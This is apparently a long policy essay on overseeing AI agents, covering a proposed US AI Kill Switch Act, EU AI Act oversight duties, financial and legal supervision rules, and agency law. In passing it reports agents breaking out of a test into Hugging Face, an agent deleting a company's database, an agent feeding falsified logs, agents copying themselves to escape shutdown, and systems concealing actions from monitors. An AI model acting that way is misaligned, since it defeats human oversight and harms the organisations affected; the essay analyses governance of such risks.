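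Resident evaluators have access like a bank examiner's and can see an agent misbehave on the day it happens, which no annual inspection can match. But a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change, while METR can only write a report. In METR's first large assessment of Anthropic, in November, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its conclusion and separately criticised one of Anthropic's own risk reports, so the arrangement allows some independence.

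### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the federal government explicit power to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, or a system that incorporates one. It offers that technology to others, for example through an API. And it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment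 and every year after that.

The revenue condition may leave a gap for new models. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill doesn't cover its developer during the months when people know least about the model. DHS could close this gap by rule.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop their models from running, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is any of the following outside structured testing:

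- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that nobody intended and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

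Once DHS has consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that such an incident has occurred, it may order any proportionate action. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must verify this and report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The order remains in force throughout. The company can also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

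The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations, in each case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. How much these penalties deter a company depends on its size. A company that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so $20 million is nearly 15 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15% of one day's revenue.

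Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties in those areas. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

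Chen (2026) reports in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that Governor Gavin Newsom's September executive order calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. A panel can design a shutdown requirement, but a legislature or an authorized agency would have to impose it on companies.

### Who should decide, and when

Supporters of a shutdown power argue that companies can't be left to make this decision alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut a system down when it escapes control. A developer also loses revenue and time by stopping, and may misjudge the danger. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. The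 duty to have a working shutdown mechanism would be useful even if DHS never issued an order, because companies would have to build and test one in advance.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does specify who decides. A single cabinet member can issue an order without a judge's prior approval, and the company must obey while it appeals. A government in a dispute with an AI company could misuse that power, but requiring a judge's approval first would delay the response to a real emergency by hours or days. One compromise, which the bill does not include, would be to let an order take effect at once but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it.

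The triggers for DHS's emergency power are both too broad and too narrow. The definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, and an agent that changes a safety restriction without permission could meet it. Read literally, that might include a coding agent that disables a check on one customer's computer. The proportionality requirement should rule out a national shutdown over such a case, but DHS decides what is proportionate. The triggers are too narrow because DHS can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. If evaluators found that a released model was likely to attack hospitals, DHS could not yet use the power.

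The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the agents came out of a structured test, which the bill excludes, and that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers technology offered to others. Both points are arguable. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents operating on another company's servers are no longer in one. One of OpenAI's released models also took part. Congress could remove the doubt before an emergency by stating that a test ends when the system leaves its test environment.

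### What an order would shut off

Stopping a model also stops everything built on it. If DHS ordered a developer to shut down the model behind the hypothetical payment agent because of an incident elsewhere, the firm's clients would have the inconvenience of paying bills by hand. A hospital may be less able to tolerate delay. Suppose an agent sorts 600 test results a day by urgency and the staff can sort 200 without it. By the end of the first day, 400 results would be waiting, some of them urgent.

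In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner), Bambauer and Nguyen (2026) argue that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters worry about. They want regulation to focus on testing, secure design and resilience. A central way to shut down a widely used model would certainly attract hackers, and a false order could do as much damage as a real one. But the companies that serve these models can already turn them off. The bill would require them to keep that ability and would let a government official demand its use, so the additional risk depends on how DHS sends its orders and how companies verify them.

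The bill gives dependent users some protection. When DHS writes the rules on shutdown capability, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The section on emergency orders protects users less. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but DHS doesn't have to weigh the harm to people who rely on the system or give a minimum period of notice. Adding both requirements, with an exception for immediate danger to life, would answer much of the objection.

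Even if a regulator shows restraint, hospitals and firms may lose a model through an outage or the developer's own decision. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some hospitals now design a way to shut off an AI tool before they start using it. A sensible design also covers what staff will do after the tool is shut off. The hospital in the invented case needs people who can sort the urgent results by hand, or a second system that uses a different model.

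### Copies beyond the developer's reach

An order to a developer works only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the developer lacks that control. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and gives the firm falsified logs. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no way to switch the agent off.

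The AI Kill Switch Act would probably fail here. The developer may be covered but can't carry out the order. The firm can carry it out, but is unlikely to earn the $500 million from the technology that would bring it under the Act. DHS could widen the definition by rule, but only if it foresees the problem.

This is the normal situation when weights are publicly available. The bill directs DHS to consider how a company makes its weights available when deciding whom to cover, but doesn't specify what a company that publishes them must be able to do. If the duty applies only to copies the company runs itself, it doesn't reach any downloaded copy. If it applies to all copies, no covered company could publish weights and comply. The second reading would ban large companies from releasing open weights, and Congress should have to debate such a ban openly instead of leaving it to a definition.

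Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully act quickly to cut off the electricity to an agent, a last resort that might otherwise work on any copy, wherever it came from. Officials would first have to find the machines, which is harder than finding the site where a model was trained, because running a model takes far less computing power. Data centres also have their own generators, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order to the data centre's operator, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the time that takes.

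Orders to other companies are more promising for these copies. A hosting company can switch off rented machines, and a bank can block a credential. The bill could also cover a cloud company that sells access to someone else's open model, if the company earns enough from those sales. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A government that wants a usable shutdown power would need an up-to-date list of whom to call at these companies and the legal authority to make them act the same day.

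## Supervision duties already written into law

A duty to supervise an AI agent applies before the agent causes harm, and it binds the company even if no regulator is watching. Regulators usually order a company to stop an agent only after it has caused harm. The EU AI Act creates supervision duties for high-risk AI systems, though they do not apply yet. Securities firms, lawyers and company directors have had supervision duties for much longer.

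### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, not by how autonomous it is or how much money it could lose. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess under EU law. Others are high-risk because their purpose is on a closed list in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

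The high-risk list includes screening job applicants but not paying invoices, so Nannini and colleagues treat an accounting agent as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the creditworthiness category to assessments of natural persons. The hypothetical payment agent would therefore be high-risk if it also scored individual customers from their personal finances, but not if it scored companies from their balance sheets.

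A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer is not enough to keep a general-purpose agent outside the rules. The Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

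Oddly, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm's duties could therefore depend on how the provider markets the agent. If the provider sells it only for paying invoices, the firm has no duties under Article 26, which covers deployers of high-risk systems. If the provider advertises it for "any office task, from invoices to hiring", the whole system may be high-risk. On a literal reading, Article 26 would then apply to the firm even though it uses the agent only for invoices.

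A deployer can also become a provider. If the firm set an invoice agent to screen job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to give the firm technical documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The firm could then have to meet a provider's duties without that information or access.

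Adding a person to approve the results does not change a system's classification. At most, human involvement can help show that the agent's task is minor enough for an exemption, for example because it only prepares material for a decision, but this exemption is not available if the system profiles people. Splitting the work among several agents does not change the classification either. If one agent extracts data from CVs, a second ranks the candidates and a third invites the best ones to interviews, the European Commission would assess all three as one system because together they influence who gets the job.

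Some cases remain unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. They also ask whether an agent that trains staff within a company falls under the entry for vocational training institutions.

Classifying systems by purpose makes sense for software that scores or recommends, since the harm depends on how people use the output, but it works less well for agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine coding work, which is not on the list. On November 16, 2026, two groups that advise the Commission on science and ethics called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The last two criteria would cover the payment agent, but the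 advisers cannot change the Act.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

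In the current text published by the European Commission, the system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

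None of this requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 has only one such rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities.

Baum and colleagues say the advance rules they propose are arguably compatible with Article 14. That seems right for much of the article, which a provider could meet by letting the deployer set limits and escalation rules. But the article also requires oversight during use, so the provider would still need to supply live information and a working way to stop the agent.

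To meet the requirement to halt in a safe state, the provider of the recruitment agents would have to do more than stop the ranking model if rejection emails were already queued. It would also have to cancel or at least hold the emails, and show which candidates had already received one. Gardhouse and colleagues call the article naive because it assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. The criticism is fair for reversal, since nobody can unsend a rejection. It is less convincing for halting, which many providers could do much better than they do now.

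Understanding the system may be the hardest requirement to meet. The system provider needs detailed information about the underlying model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour changes during use in ways that cannot be traced. A provider could lock the model version, limit what the agent can remember between tasks and test each update, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

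### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Under Article 26, as published by the European Commission, a deployer must take measures to ensure it uses a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months.

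If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A purely financial fault may not meet this test, so even if the payment agent were high-risk, Article 26 might not require the firm to suspend it for paying suppliers ten times too much.

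The six-month minimum for logs is short. An applicant who discovers after eight months that an employer's agent rejected nearly everyone over 50 might find the evidence gone. Because the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, an employer should probably keep its logs at least as long as applicants can bring a claim.

The evidence of oversight that matters is a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalating a problem and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies point to an organisation chart instead.

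### Must deployers use the oversight that providers design?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act leaves a gap between the two articles. Providers must build or specify oversight measures, but deployers do not clearly have to carry them out. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe passively and suspend use when a serious risk appears. The deployers' only explicit oversight duty is to appoint competent people.

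The wording of Article 26 supports a contrary reading. A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that the deployer will implement those measures and may choose only how to do so.

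Suppose the instructions for a recruitment agent require a trained recruiter to review every rejection before the applicant receives it. The agent proposes 300 rejections a day, and a proper review takes three minutes, so reviewing them all takes 15 hours. The employer assigns one trained recruiter for one hour a day, which leaves 12 seconds for each applicant. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the employer may have done enough by appointing a competent person. On the opposite reading, it has broken the instructions and failed to give the recruiter the necessary support.

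The contrary reading seems better where the instructions are this specific. Article 14 lets the provider comply by specifying measures for the deployer, which would make little sense if the deployer could ignore them. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Act sets no minimum. If the instructions only require the employer to "monitor the system appropriately", the employer has little to do under either reading. A provider also has reason to write vague instructions, which make its product easier to sell, or impossibly strict ones, which help it blame the customer later.

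No court has decided what a deployer must do when the instructions are vague or unrealistic. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and those guidelines could settle the question.

### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus described earlier, postponed Articles 14 and 26 to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment agents, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product law. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

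The Act will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment agent put into use in November 2027 without any Article 26 duties, as long as the agent stays much the same, which agents rarely do. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the Act doesn't settle this, and a provider could be tempted to delay a safer model to avoid the rules.

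The hypothetical bookkeeping firm already has one milder duty. All providers and deployers, whatever the risk class, must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems. The same amendments also list agents among the technologies that bodies can apply to assess, under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This entry creates no duty for anyone who uses an agent.

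### Supervision in finance, law and company boards

Under Article 26, if EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following those rules. Legislators evidently considered these rules sufficient, and trading firms have long experience of supervising fast software.

The table compares rules from three fields. Rule 3110 comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers algorithmic trading. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. The directors' duty comes from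 court decisions in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated.

| Rule | Who or what is supervised | Who must supervise | Records | What counts as breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | People who work for a broker, and its lines of business | The firm, through named and qualified supervisors | Written procedures, evidence of reviews, inspection reports | A system that isn't reasonably designed or that nobody carries out, even if no one loses money |
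| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Orders sent through the broker's access, including customers' orders | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls each year | A written description of the controls, annual reviews, certifications | Controls not reasonably designed to block excessive or mistaken orders |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading algorithms and their orders | The investment firm, through traders and separate risk staff | Which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order | A missing or ineffective control, such as no way to cancel open orders |
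| ABA Model Rule 5.3 | People who are not lawyers but assist one | Managing and supervising lawyers | No general supervision log; separate rules cover clients' money | No reasonable effort to supervise, or failing to correct known misconduct in time |
| Delaware oversight duty | The company's legal compliance and central risks | Directors, and officers within their own areas | No fixed form, but minutes and board papers serve as evidence | Bad faith, by making no attempt at oversight or knowingly ignoring warnings |

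### Limits and kill functions in securities trading

The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without any checks. A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance and block orders that exceed them. It must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer whose software sends the orders.

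The EU rules require a *kill function*, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue. It cannot undo completed trades. The firm's compliance staff must at all times either have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. In the invented case, a five-second alert would usually arrive before the agent sent its next payment, 43 seconds later.

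### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's October 2013 order, its first under the market access rule, explains how the loss happened.

Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

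When the market opened, the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg was meant to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg. The server therefore sent millions of orders while processing just 212 from customers. These led to about four million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second.

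Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Once trading began, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

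The Knight account that received the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have taken effect within about a second.

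The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls to stop mistaken orders just before they were sent to the market, limits tied to its total exposure, and procedures for installing software and responding to failures. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant. Investors rescued the company with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

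The Knight case is good evidence about supervision. Knight's staff were present, qualified and looking for the fault, but still needed most of an hour because no control worked without their intervention. The case cannot show how an AI agent might misjudge a task, because Knight's software was deterministic and involved no AI model.

### What FINRA has said about AI agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that firms struggle to trace a decision. It suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person should be involved, recording agents' actions, and restricting what they can do.

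These are points to consider, not new rules, but FINRA maintains that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires the firm to supervise the employee who uses the agent and the business the agent carries out, although it does not treat the agent itself as a person to supervise. A broker whose agent emails unsuitable advice to customers would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody had a duty to check the emails.

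Since 2017, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy to register and pass an exam, as traders do. For an AI agent, the same approach would identify a person at the brokerage who answers for its instructions, tools and permissions. That person could not answer for the model's training, which took place at another company.

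### Lawyers and their assistants

Lawyers have long delegated research and drafting to assistants while remaining responsible for the result. Under Model Rule 5.3, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that assistants act in line with lawyers' professional duties. A direct supervisor must make similar efforts for each assistant. Lawyers answer for an assistant's misconduct if they ordered or approved it, or if they knew about it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and did nothing, but the rule does not make them automatically responsible for every mistake.

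*Formal Opinion 512*, which the ABA issued in July 2024, applies this and other duties to generative AI. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the policies. How thoroughly a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory. It covers tools that produce text on request and has no separate rules for agents.

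The opinion's approach works well for a tool that only drafts, because a lawyer can read the draft before signing it. The lawyer loses that opportunity when an agent also files documents with a court or emails the other side. To comply, a firm would probably need to require approval before anything leaves the office.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama held individual lawyers responsible for citations that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had added the citations to court filings without checking them. The judge disqualified three lawyers from the case, including a practice leader whose name was on the filings and who had not checked the citations either. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse. The court relied on its own power to punish misconduct, not Rule 5.3, but it made much the same distinction between a firm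 with reasonable measures and a supervisor who fails to apply them.

### Directors

Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later Delaware cases, directors must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore what it reports. They do not have to watch individual employees, let alone individual agents. Carelessness alone does not make directors liable, so shareholders seldom win these cases.

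In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee, regular discussion or reporting process for food safety, the company's most important risk. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's confirmed that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

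If the invented bookkeeping firm were a Delaware corporation, the safety of clients' money would be as central to it as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that had never asked how the agent was limited or who could stop it would be in a weak legal position. But a board that received a short report every quarter would probably avoid liability, even if the report was poor and the cap far too high. The duty ensures that someone senior asks about the agent, but does little to make the controls good.

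Shareholders can apply pressure at a lower threshold. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, said in its 2025 guidelines that it might recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI had caused material harm. The guidelines refer to AI in general, not specifically to agents.

### What carries over to AI agents

The market access rule is the easiest to apply to AI agents, because it controls orders regardless of who or what produced them. In the invented case, the bank is the closest counterpart to the broker, because every payment goes through it even though it doesn't run the firm's agent. A similar rule for banks would require them to agree an hourly limit with each business customer and hold any payment above it. This limit would work like the hourly cap described earlier, even if the firm had set none of its own. But banks would face complaints about delayed payments,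 and might respond by agreeing to limits so high that they rarely stop a payment.

To keep supervision independent, Rule 3110 also generally bars supervisors from reviewing their own work or reporting to the people they supervise. The equivalent for agents is a monitor that the agent cannot alter and a human reviewer whose bonus doesn't depend on how many payments go out on time.

Other parts of these rules, such as FINRA's annual compliance meeting, work only because a person is being supervised. Baum and colleagues explain that a manager can rely on a subordinate's training and knowledge of the organisation, ask whether the subordinate understands why a task matters, and may be able to correct a misunderstanding by talking it through. A manager can't reliably do any of this with an AI agent, so the advance rules have to spell out what a subordinate would already know.

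The risk of losing a licence and a career also discourages brokers from cheating customers, even when nobody is checking. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the firm's controls have to make up for the missing deterrent. Some legal provisions also depend on a person having broken the law. Under the US Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can punish a firm for failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks securities law. If only an AI agent made the error, there may be no such person, and the SEC would need to rely on a rule about the firm's own controls.

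Sampling work, a standard way to supervise employees, works differently with agents. If 50 clerks process payments, one clerk's bad habit affects about 2% of them, and a supervisor who checks ten payments at random has an 18% chance of seeing it. One agent doing all the work can repeat the same error in every payment, so the supervisor would see it in the first payment checked, but by then it may have affected every client. Supervisors therefore have to sample an agent's work early and often, particularly after an update.

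Rules that depend on what the supervisor knows are less effective when an agent acts quickly. A lawyer breaches the last part of Rule 5.3 by learning of misconduct in time to act and doing nothing, and a director can breach the oversight duty by ignoring a warning. An agent can do its damage before anyone learns of the problem, as happened at PocketOS, so nearly all the protection has to come from the duty to put measures in place beforehand.

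Article 26 resembles the lawyers' rule more than the market access rule. It requires competent people, monitoring and suspension, but no fixed limit on what the system can do. A deployer could comply by appointing a well-trained overseer who, like Knight's engineers, has no control that takes effect before they find out what is wrong. Whether such a control exists depends on what the provider built under Article 14 and wrote into the instructions. When the Commission writes its guidelines on Article 26, it could say that adequate oversight of agents able to cause serious harm within minutes includes an automatic limit.

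## When an agent's act binds or is attributed to its principal

If the hypothetical bookkeeping firm employed a clerk to pay suppliers, established rules would determine when the clerk's acts counted as the firm's. Most of these rules come from the common law of agency, which judges developed for people who act on behalf of others. The firm's AI agent does the same work but does not have the clerk's legal status, and courts have only begun to decide what difference that makes.

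### How agency law works between people

Agency requires consent from both sides and the principal's right to control the agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the principal must be able to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship at any time, but doesn't have to watch the agent.

*Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands that to include. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, though another service costs $75. The boss stressed urgency and never mentioned price, so the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the more expensive service.

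*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a company tells its paper supplier that a clerk handles the ordering, but privately tells the clerk never to spend more than $1,000. If the clerk orders $8,000 worth, the company generally has to pay, unless an order of that size should have made the supplier suspicious. *Ratification* happens after the agent has acted. If the company learns that an order was unauthorised and keeps the paper anyway, the law treats the order as authorised.

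A legal agent owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care. The agent must also stay within its actual authority, pass on relevant information, and keep the principal's property separate and accounted for. An agent that breaks these duties may have to return money, forfeit its compensation, or even pay punitive damages. An agent that makes a contract without revealing the principal's existence becomes a party to it, because the other side was relying on the agent to perform.

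The hypothetical firm is a legal agent because its clients authorised it to pay suppliers from their accounts. It owes them all these duties whatever software it uses. If the software pays $5,000 on a $500 invoice, the firm has spent money the client never authorised it to spend, and the use of software is no defence. The debate about the legal status of AI agents therefore matters fairly little to the clients, and more to people who have no such relationship with the firm.

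### Why an AI agent does not fit

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't consent, owe duties or hold assets. Making it a party to a contract therefore wouldn't give the other side anyone else to sue.

Some of these duties are hard to apply to AI agents. A legal agent must tell its principal about important facts it knows or should know. Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows", and that researchers still can't say how accurately models report what they know.

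Implied authority raises a similar problem because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood. That test would work for the courier, but less well for another of Kolt's examples, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers. A human agent with such vague instructions might have a duty to ask for clarification, and Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask too.

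### A tool, or something like an agent

One response is to treat the AI agent as a tool and its acts as the user's own. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, took this view in 2006, comparing software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine" (quoted in Kolt). If an agent is a tool, there is no need to ask whether it had authority to send an order. Kolt replies that such descriptions are out of date, because current agents can deceive people and withhold information. That is true of the technology, but an agent with these abilities still belongs to someone, so they don't show that the law should stop treating agents as tools.

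Desai and Riedl also regard AI agents as tools. They use agency law to identify harms and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. An agent that buys something online needs the seller's cooperation, usually through an API, and the seller can require the agent to identify its principal and the limits of its authority, both of which a human agent might lie about. Desai and Riedl also want developers to build the duty of loyalty into model training, which they think computer scientists have neglected.

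Their argument about APIs is weaker for agents that use ordinary websites by clicking and typing. A seller can't demand an agent's credentials if it mistakes the agent for a human customer, and several widely used agents present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

The other response is to apply agency rules by analogy. Kolt is often grouped with supporters of this approach but is more cautious, using agency law as "an analytic lens" without arguing that courts should apply it directly. Kolt values agency law mainly for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion. Kolt also mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as the AI agent becomes more autonomous.

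Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt mostly about remedies. Kolt wants AI agents to serve a broader range of interests than their users' own. Desai and Riedl answer that developers already train models to balance helpfulness against honesty and harmlessness, and that serving many interests is unworkable without a way to rank them when they conflict. Kolt concedes that how to rank them is an open question.

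The working group convened by IMDA briefly considered whether a deployer might be responsible under agency law because it had authorised the agent's actions, then gave priority to contract and tort.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, three researchers at Harvard, prefer to compare AI systems to animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they draw on medieval English law to sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They compare a city chatbot that gives bad legal advice to a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, both of which have owners who can pay. They compare a dangerous system that nobody controls to a wolf. This approach avoids the question of authority, since an owner can be liable for a bite without having authorised it. But because animals don't make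 contracts, the comparison doesn't help with the $8,000 paper purchase.

### Contracts, employees' wrongs and the principal's own carelessness

Asking whether a company is "responsible" for its agent raises at least three separate questions, and their answers can differ.

| Question | If a person acted | If an AI agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract bind the principal? | Yes, with actual or apparent authority or after ratification | Probably, if the message reasonably appears to come from the principal |
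| Must the principal pay for someone else's wrong? | Yes, if an employee committed it in the course of the job | Unsettled, because software can't commit a legal wrong |
| Was the principal itself careless? | It depends on how the principal chose and supervised the person | It depends on how the principal chose and supervised the software |

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to spend no more than $1,000, and the agent orders $8,000 of paper. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the company placed the order and must pay, unless the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong. Apparent authority leads to the same result here, so the choice of theory often makes no practical difference. It could matter if the company had never dealt with the supplier. Apparent authority would then be harder to establish, because the company would have told the supplier nothing about who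 may order, but under the tool theory the order would still be the company's own.

The company can also weaken its limit by failing to enforce it. The law firm FKKS suggests that implied authority might arise when a user repeatedly lets an agent perform a type of task without intervening. A company that has paid twelve orders above $1,000 without complaint will struggle to argue that the thirteenth was unauthorised.

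Replacing a person with software changes vicarious liability most. If the hypothetical firm's clerk carelessly emails a supplier's bank login to a fraudster, who steals $20,000, and the clerk owed the supplier a duty of care, the firm must pay even if it trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. If an AI agent sends the same email, no employee has committed a wrong for which the firm could be vicariously liable. The supplier has to prove that the firm itself was careless, or find another basis for the claim. Automating the job has therefore reduced the firm's liability for the same loss.

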